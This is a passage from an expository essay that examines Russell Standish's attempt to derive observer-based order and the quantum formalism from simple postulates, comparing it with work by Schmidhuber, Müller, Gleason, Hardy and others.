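Even this condition doesn't remove white rabbits. The majority of 101 fair coin tosses is itself a fair coin toss. If an observer feeds a universal machine with the majorities of successive blocks of 101 bits, the observer resists errors well, but every meaning has the same measure as without the voting, so white rabbits are as common as before. Standish instead needs most of the measure of possible continuations of a given orderly past to go to meanings that the observer regards as a normal next moment. This would solve the problem, but so far it is an assumption about the observer,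 and it still has to be derived.

### Two other ways to get lasting order

Schmidhuber explains order by weighting whole histories. In October 1999 he wrote on Dai's list that the chance of a future, given the past, is proportional to the prior weight of the past and future together. As in Hutter's argument, an orderly past will therefore probably have an orderly future. He added that the anthropic principle alone can't predict this, since many universes start like ours and become irregular later. James Higgo replied that we don't experience the irregular branches because we don't survive in them: "You 'die' billions of times every microsecond." That would explain why we never see lethal disorder, but not why we never see harmless disorder, such as a rabbit on the ceiling.

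Schmidhuber's speed prior also assigns lower probability to histories that take longer to compute. *Computing Randomness* (Schmidhuber, 2001) describes an algorithm, FAST, that computes every history almost as quickly as that history's fastest program. Each new bit of a truly random history at least doubles the computing time, so 20 random bits multiply it by more than a million. Observers should therefore expect to be in a history that is quick to compute.

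The speed prior predicts that a fast algorithm probably generates the moments at which radioactive atoms decay, even though they look random. In December 2000, a member of Dai's list objected that the prior makes a random string of $n$ bits far too unlikely, with a probability of about $2^{-2n}$ instead of $2^{-n}$. Schmidhuber replied that his other priors also give vanishing probability to truly random universes. Those priors allow apparent randomness generated by an algorithm too slow for anyone to detect, whereas the speed prior requires the algorithm to be fast. Finding the algorithm behind radioactive decay would strongly support him, but failing to find it would be weak evidence against him because there are so many algorithms to try. Standish doesn't need such an algorithm, since his observers can treat the decays as noise.

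Markus Müller's *Law without law* contains a theorem that regularities tend to persist. The theorem assumes that algorithmic probability governs an observer's successive states. If a computer can answer a yes-or-no question about those states, and the answer has been yes every time so far, the chance of another yes approaches 1 as the run gets longer.

A simplified version of the argument shows why. A short program can answer yes forever, so the endless run of yeses has some positive weight $w$. Let $e_n$ be the weight of the histories in which the first no comes after $n$ yeses. Histories with different $n$ don't overlap, so the $e_n$ add up to at most 1. The chance of a no after $n$ yeses is at most $e_n/w$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. If $w$ is 1/1,024, this chance can exceed 1 percent at no more than 102,400 steps, however long the observer lives. Under the uniform measure,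 the endless run of yeses has zero weight and the argument fails.

Müller's theorem covers successful predictions as well as the absence of dragons, and it doesn't depend on evolution. It allows exceptions like Finney's. A program that outputs yes a million times and then no is short, so a break after exactly a million steps is more likely than one after a typical number of similar size. The theorem also requires accepting Müller's initial postulate. His later work includes thought experiments in which an observer becomes two, so that no single random variable describes what "the" observer thinks. Standish, who assumes a separate observer for each possible experience, faces the same difficulty.

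### The Occam catastrophe

A strong preference for simplicity creates the opposite problem. The simplest worlds have the most weight, but nothing lives in them. Without some further restriction, observers should expect to see a world with almost nothing in it. Standish calls this the Occam catastrophe.

The anthropic principle prevents it by excluding worlds that can't contain the observer. In the earlier example of the observer who counts zeros, one meaning of one bit has half the total weight. If a world needs at least five bits to contain an observer, the one-bit and three-bit meanings drop out, and the five-bit meanings rise from an eighth of the weight to half of what remains. The razor then selects the simplest worlds that meet this minimum. George, another list member, had described the same tradeoff in July 1999, saying that worlds large enough to support consciousness are exponentially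 rarer than the small ones that can't.

In 2005, Finney wondered on Dai's list whether our universe is close to the minimum complexity needed for observers. Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton with very simple rules, yet it allows computation and might allow intelligence to evolve. Our physics looks much more complicated. He concluded that either our universe is much simpler than we think, or such simple worlds can't produce stable living beings. Researchers could in principle test the second possibility by studying what evolves in such worlds.

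The anthropic principle usually looks obvious because the physical world produced the people who observe it, but in Standish's theory the world is an interpretation of a bitstring and doesn't produce its observer. He compares this to a virtual reality, where a player can explore a world whose laws wouldn't allow a brain to exist, since the player's own brain is outside it. In 2005 he told Dai's list that he considered it a mystery why observers find a token of themselves in the reality they see.

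In *Theory of Nothing*, Standish uses the catastrophe to argue that consciousness requires self-awareness. If observers didn't have to find themselves in the worlds they see, they would see almost empty worlds. We don't, so something must require observers to find themselves in their world. His explanation is that a conscious being must be aware of itself, so its world must contain something it can recognise as itself. He was more tentative in 2001, when he wrote on the list that self-reflection might be important but that he was "only guessing".

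The inference assumes that the rest of the theory is correct. Someone who doubts the uniform measure or the sampling rule can instead take our complicated surroundings as evidence against those assumptions. Standish also offers another way to avoid the catastrophe in the 2004 paper, suggesting that conscious experience may need a world of some minimum complexity. This would exclude the empty worlds whether or not their observers were self-aware.

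Self-awareness may also be too weak a requirement. A player in a virtual reality can be fully self-aware while seeing only a crude avatar, or no body at all. To exclude such worlds, Standish needs the stronger requirement that observers find a body whose workings could produce their thoughts, under laws that allow such a body to exist.

Standish regards the claim as falsifiable. A conscious creature that wasn't self-aware would refute it, but whether anyone could identify one depends on what "self-aware" means. If it means recognising oneself in a mirror, young babies are a likely counterexample, since they fail that test and most people believe they are conscious. If a vague sense of having a body is enough, almost any animal that seems conscious will also seem self-aware. Standish would have to choose a definition of self-awareness, and also a test for consciousness that doesn't rely on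 creatures reporting their own experiences, because any creature that can report them already shows some self-awareness.

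## From observation to the quantum formalism

Standish's last step is to derive quantum mechanics from two assumptions about observers. Textbooks introduce its main rules as postulates, without explaining why they hold.

### The rules he wants to derive

Quantum mechanics represents the state of a system by a vector in a complex Hilbert space. For a given measurement, the vector is a list of numbers called amplitudes, one for each possible outcome. Amplitudes can be complex numbers, which have the form $x+iy$ with $i^2=-1$. In a Hilbert space one can add vectors, multiply them by numbers and take the inner product of two vectors, which measures how much they overlap. The space must also be complete, meaning that if the vectors in a sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, they approach some vector in the space.

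The Born rule gives the probability of an outcome as the squared size of its amplitude. If an electron's spin along a vertical axis has amplitude 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down, a measurement will find up with probability 0.36 and down with probability 0.64.

Between measurements, the state changes according to the Schrödinger equation. In suitable units,

$$\frac{d\psi}{dt}=-iH\psi$$

The Hamiltonian $H$ represents the system's energy. It is Hermitian, a symmetry property that keeps the total probability at 1. The equation is linear, so the sum of two solutions is another solution. The amplitudes for two routes to the same outcome therefore add and, unlike probabilities, can cancel.

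### TIME and PROJECTION

The TIME postulate is that every observer experiences an ordered sequence of moments. Standish argues that even a Turing machine needs time to separate the states it passes through.

Under the PROJECTION postulate, an observation divides an ensemble of possibilities into outcomes, each with its own observer. Nothing distinguishes these observers beforehand, so each one's outcome appears random. Standish relates this to an idea of Bruno Marchal, another member of the everything-list.

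Standish justifies both postulates by arguing that observers need a complex world, and that the preference for simplicity favours the simplest process that can produce one. In *Theory of Nothing* he identifies that process as evolution, which needs variation, selection and inheritance. *Evolution in the Multiverse* identifies two of these in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every possible outcome happens in some branch of history. An organism's offspring take different forms in different branches, which provides variation, and the anthropic principle selects the branches that lead to observers. Inheritance requires later moments to depend on earlier ones, so it needs time.

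This is a reasonable motive for the postulates, but ordinary chance could provide the variation too. In a world where people repeatedly roll a die, each roll could produce six observers, one for each face. That world would satisfy TIME and PROJECTION with entirely classical probabilities. Anything specifically quantum must therefore enter at a later step.

### The derivation in order

Standish writes $\psi(t)$ for the ensemble of possibilities at time $t$, and later calls this ensemble an observer moment. A measurement divides $\psi$ into parts $\psi_a$, one for each outcome $a$, whose measures add up to 1. At this stage $\psi$ need not be a vector.

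For any set $A$ of outcomes, the projection $\mathcal P_A$ keeps the part of $\psi$ where the outcome belongs to $A$. Standish defines addition for two different outcomes by

$$\mathcal P_{\{a\}}+\mathcal P_{\{b\}}=\mathcal P_{\{a,b\}}$$

so the plus sign initially means "or". For a die, adding the projections for 2, 4 and 6 gives the projection for "even". It may look as if the plus sign already assumes linearity, but Standish treats it as a label that only later acquires the properties of ordinary addition.

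He then uses Kolmogorov's axioms, the standard rules of probability. One of them makes the probabilities of non-overlapping sets add up. Standish assumes that the same formula holds for overlapping sets, and even for a set added to itself:

$$P\big((a\mathcal P_A+b\mathcal P_B)\psi\big)=a\,P(\mathcal P_A\psi)+b\,P(\mathcal P_B\psi)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. Adding "even" to itself three times gives 1.5, which can't be a probability. Standish interprets such totals as measures of observers, where $a$ observers choose to test for $A$ and find it, and $b$ observers choose to test for $B$ and find it. He then allows the weights to be complex, because "the most general measure distributions are complex", so the weighted combinations form a complex vector space.

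Next he defines the inner product. If $\phi$ has weights $\phi_a$ and $\xi$ has weights $\xi_a$, then

$$\langle\phi,\xi\rangle=\sum_a\phi_a^*\,\xi_a\,P(\psi_a)$$

where the star reverses the sign of the imaginary part. (An early version of the paper misprints $\xi_a$ as $\psi_a$.) Dividing $\psi_a$ by $\sqrt{P(\psi_a)}$ gives it length 1, and the squared overlap of $\psi$ with the result is $P(\psi_a)$. This is the Born rule.

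To prove that the space is complete, Standish uses the axiom that if sets of outcomes shrink to nothing, their probabilities shrink to zero. This implies that projections onto shrinking sets converge, but completeness requires more sequences to converge than the proof covers. Suppose outcome $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$, and consider the sums $\psi_1+2\psi_2+\dots+N\psi_N$. Their squared lengths approach 6 and they get arbitrarily close to one another, but their limit has infinitely many different weights, which no finite combination of projections has. This gap is easy to repair, since one can add the missing limits to any space with an inner product.

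Finally, Standish writes the most general law of change as $d\psi/dt=\mathcal H(\psi)$. He argues that $\mathcal H$ is linear because each $\psi_a$ must also be a solution, since observing a system doesn't change its physics. The total probability must stay at 1, so

$$\langle\psi,\mathcal H\psi\rangle+\langle\mathcal H\psi,\psi\rangle=0$$

This makes $\mathcal H$ equal to $i$ times a Hermitian operator, as in the Schrödinger equation.

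### A spin measured along two axes

Suppose an electron's spin is up with probability 0.36 and down with probability 0.64. In Standish's construction, $\psi=\psi_{up}+\psi_{down}$. Dividing the parts by 0.6 and 0.8 gives two vectors of length 1, $e_{up}$ and $e_{down}$, with

$$\psi=0.6\,e_{up}+0.8\,e_{down}$$

The inner product contains $P(\psi_{up})=0.36$ by definition. Squaring 0.6 therefore gives 0.36, as the Born rule requires, but this only recovers the probability that was put in, and the same construction would do so for a weighted coin.

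A second measurement is a better test. Turn the apparatus by 90 degrees, so that the spin is either right or left. In quantum mechanics the amplitudes for up and down are 0.6 and $0.8e^{i\theta}$, where $\theta$ is their relative phase. It doesn't affect the vertical measurement, but the probability of right is

$$\tfrac12\left|0.6+0.8e^{i\theta}\right|^2=0.5+0.48\cos\theta$$

If the phase is zero, right and left have probabilities 0.98 and 0.02. If it is 90 degrees, both have probability 0.5.

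Standish's construction doesn't determine which is correct. One could take the vector for "right" to be $(e_{up}+e_{down})/\sqrt2$, which gives 0.98. But $(e_{up}+i\,e_{down})/\sqrt2$ also has length 1 and gives equal chances of up and down, and choosing it gives 0.5. Nothing in the construction connects either vector to the horizontal direction.

Kolmogorov's axioms constrain each measurement separately, so they would allow this electron to be right with any probability from 0 to 1, while quantum mechanics allows only values from 0.02 to 0.98. This restriction must come from some relation between the two measurements, and in Standish's derivation only the complex weights could provide one.

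### Whether complex weights can do the work

The projections all commute, meaning their order makes no difference. Keeping the even faces of a die and then those no greater than 3 leaves only 2, and so does the reverse order. Spin measurements along different axes don't commute. An electron that is up along the horizontal axis is measured as up along the vertical axis only half the time. Projections defined by subsets of one set of outcomes can't produce this behaviour.

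Standish recognises that he needs other measurements and asks what an observer with measure −1 could be. He answers that non-positive weights correspond to observers who measure something that doesn't commute with our own measurement. His example is that $e_{up}+e_{down}$ and $e_{up}-e_{down}$ give the same vertical results but opposite horizontal ones. This is true in quantum mechanics, but the example assumes a connection between changing a sign and making a horizontal measurement, which Standish still has to prove.

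The weights also follow two incompatible rules. Doubling a state doubles its measure under the formula that counts observers, but quadruples its squared length under the inner product. In the spin example, the first rule gives $\psi_{up}-\psi_{down}$ a measure of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, while the second gives it a squared length of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. For a single outcome, the rules agree only if its weight is 0 or 1. Standish could keep the first rule for counting observers and use the second for probabilities, but he would then need another reason for squaring the weights, the part of the Born rule that most needs explaining.

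Standish's reason for choosing complex numbers dates from June 1999, when he wrote on Dai's list that they are the most general field for a vector space. A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The quaternions, an extension of the complex numbers that uses three different square roots of −1, are not a field because their products depend on order. But there are fields larger than the complex numbers, such as the field of all ratios of polynomials with complex coefficients.

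Standish could also require that the weights include the real numbers and have sizes that behave like ordinary absolute values. A theorem of Alexander Ostrowski then leaves only the real and complex numbers, and the complex numbers are the more general of the two. Standish would still have to justify excluding quaternions, since one can build Hilbert spaces from them too. Treating weights as counts of observers would explain why the order of multiplication doesn't matter, which rules out quaternions, but it would also rule out −1 and $i$.

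It is also unclear whether complex quantum mechanics is the most general kind. *Quantum mechanics on a real Hilbert space* (Myrheim, 1999) rewrites the standard theory with real numbers. The physical states stay the same, but the real version allows a wider range of observables (measurable quantities). Which version is most general therefore depends on which part of the theory one wants to generalise.

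Continuous time gives a more specific reason to use complex numbers. In *Why are amplitudes complex?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers an operation that leaves one amplitude alone and reverses the sign of another. If change is continuous, some operation must produce this reversal when applied twice. Multiplying the second amplitude by $i$ does this, whereas using only real numbers would require a third dimension. This argument would fit well with the TIME postulate, although it already assumes that states are vectors and that sign reversals are possible.

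### Whether evolution has to be linear

Standish infers linearity from the fact that each outcome is a solution of the same equation as the whole. That isn't enough. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the amplitudes for up and down, and suppose that they obey

$$i\frac{dc_1}{dt}=|c_2|^2c_1,\qquad \frac{dc_2}{dt}=0$$

An electron whose spin is certainly up or certainly down does not change, so both states solve the equation, which also conserves total probability. A linear equation that left both states unchanged would leave every combination of them unchanged too. Under this equation, however, the relative phase of an electron with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 gradually changes, and its probability of being found with spin right falls from 0.98 to 0.02 in about 4.9 units of time.

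On a stronger reading of Standish's condition, the parts $\psi_a$ must remain solutions as the whole state evolves. Each part would then conserve its own probability, so the chance of observing up could never change. If the condition held for every measurement, nothing observable would change.

Jordan (2006), in *Assumptions that imply quantum dynamics is linear*, shows which assumptions can support a valid proof of linearity. The paper assumes the usual linear description of states and physical quantities at each moment, that a system's evolution doesn't depend on anything outside it, and that the system can be described as part of a larger one. The larger system matters because electrons can be entangled with distant partners. Different measurements of the partners sort the electrons into different mixtures with the same overall statistics. Under a nonlinear law those mixtures could evolve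 differently, so an experimenter might learn from the electrons which measurement someone had made far away.

Standish comes close to this argument when discussing the physicist Steven Weinberg's attempt at a nonlinear quantum mechanics. Weinberg had great difficulty making the theory respect causality, and Standish suggests that nonlinear terms mix up the division into outcomes over time. He adds that observers probably need at least approximate causality. This could become an anthropic argument for linearity, but only with an assumption about separate systems, which neither TIME nor PROJECTION provides.

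Conservation of probability is also not enough to make the operator Hermitian. Standish builds the inner product from the probabilities at a given moment. If we rebuild it at each later moment, the squared length of $\psi$ is always 1, however $\psi$ evolves. For example, radioactive decay in a classical world conserves total probability, even though it is irreversible and doesn't follow the Schrödinger equation. To obtain a Hermitian operator, Standish has to assume that one fixed inner product applies at all times and that evolution preserves the length of every vector.

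Standish also assumes that time is continuous. In an early version of the paper, he defended this by arguing that discrete time is a special case and so has lower measure. In the final version, he assumes continuity only to connect with conventional quantum mechanics, and notes that discrete time would lead to a difference equation instead of a differential equation.

### How the claim developed

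In the same June 1999 message on Dai's list, a reply to Christopher Maloney, Standish suggested that complex Hilbert space might be the most general structure that can contain conscious beings. He proposed to "work backwards" from it to find reasons for its properties. He already had explanations for time, the inner product and complex numbers, but was still asking "why linearity?" He wondered whether the additivity of probabilities might explain it, and he later took this approach in his paper.

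Starting from the answer is a legitimate way to find a derivation, but it raises the risk of assuming part of the result by accident. By the final version, Standish claimed to derive linearity and all the usual postulates except the correspondence principle.

The discussion on Dai's list that followed his announcement did little to clarify the quantum argument. Maloney replied the next day, 13 November, but addressed only the introduction. He objected that matching the members of Tegmark's ensemble with those of Schmidhuber's doesn't place one inside the other, any more than matching apples with oranges makes the apples a kind of orange. Standish replied two days later that he meant a correspondence that preserves structure.

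Maloney also wrote "Huh?" beside a sentence that matched infinite bitstrings one to one with the whole numbers. Standish asked, "Isn't this obvious?" The sentence is false, because there are more infinite bitstrings than whole numbers. A later version of the paper refers to finite bitstrings at that point, which makes the statement correct.

Standish leaves out the correspondence principle, the rule for turning classical quantities into quantum operators. Momentum, for instance, becomes $-i\hbar\,d/dx$, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. Without a rule like this, the Hamiltonian could be any Hermitian operator, so the derivation can't distinguish an electron in an atom from one in empty space. Standish refers to the physicist Victor Stenger, who bases the principle on fundamental symmetries. In quantum mechanics, momentum is the operator that generates shifts in space, so symmetry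 under such shifts can explain its form.

### What other derivations assume

Marchal's programme starts from a more basic point than Standish's. Marchal supposes that a person could survive the replacement of their brain by a suitable computer. Many computations would then pass through the person's present state, and the person couldn't know which would provide their next experience. Marchal looks for the logic of quantum propositions in what machines can prove about themselves, without assuming physical time. Standish reaches Hilbert space much faster, but he assumes set theory, probability theory and a time variable.

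The physicist Roy Frieden starts closer to experiments, with Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. He takes the difference between the information in the data and the information in its source, and obtains wave equations by making this difference stationary, so that small changes in the wave don't alter it. Unlike Standish's method, this gives equations of a particular form, but Frieden has to specify the source information for each problem.

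Gleason's theorem, which Andrew Gleason proved in 1957, shows how additivity can lead to the Born rule. The theorem assumes a Hilbert space and assigns a probability to every outcome of every possible measurement. An outcome's probability must be the same whichever other outcomes the measurement includes, and the probabilities in each complete measurement must add to 1. If the space has at least three dimensions, these conditions imply the Born rule, in a form that also covers mixtures of states. They don't imply it in two dimensions, where each outcome belongs to only one measurement. For example, they allow an electron's spin to be up with probability 0.36 and right with probability 1, which the Born rule rules out. Standish applies additivity to one measurement at a time, so he can't use this theorem until he has explained how different measurements share outcomes.

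*An Information-Geometric Reconstruction of Quantum Theory, I* (Goyal, 2008) starts from features of quantum experiments rather than assuming a Hilbert space. These include complementarity (some measurements exclude one another) and global gauge invariance (shifting all phases equally changes nothing observable). Standish's projections lack complementarity, and his probabilities don't determine the phases to which gauge invariance applies.

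The physicist Lucien Hardy's reconstruction of 2001 is especially useful for the choice of complex numbers. One of Hardy's five axioms concerns pairs of systems: the number of probabilities needed to specify the state of a pair must equal the product of the numbers for its parts. For spins, counting the total probability as one of the numbers, this gives:

| Amplitudes | One spin | Two spins | Number the axiom requires for two |
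|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Complex | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Quaternion | 6 | 28 | 36 |

Among amplitudes, only complex ones satisfy the axiom, so Hardy doesn't need to argue that they are the most general. Classical probability also satisfies it, with 2 numbers for one coin and 4 for two. Hardy excludes classical probability with another axiom, which requires a continuous, reversible path between any two pure states, the states that aren't mixtures of others. A coin can't go continuously from certainly heads to certainly tails without passing through uncertain states, which are mixtures, but an electron's spin can turn smoothly from up to down while remaining in a pure state.
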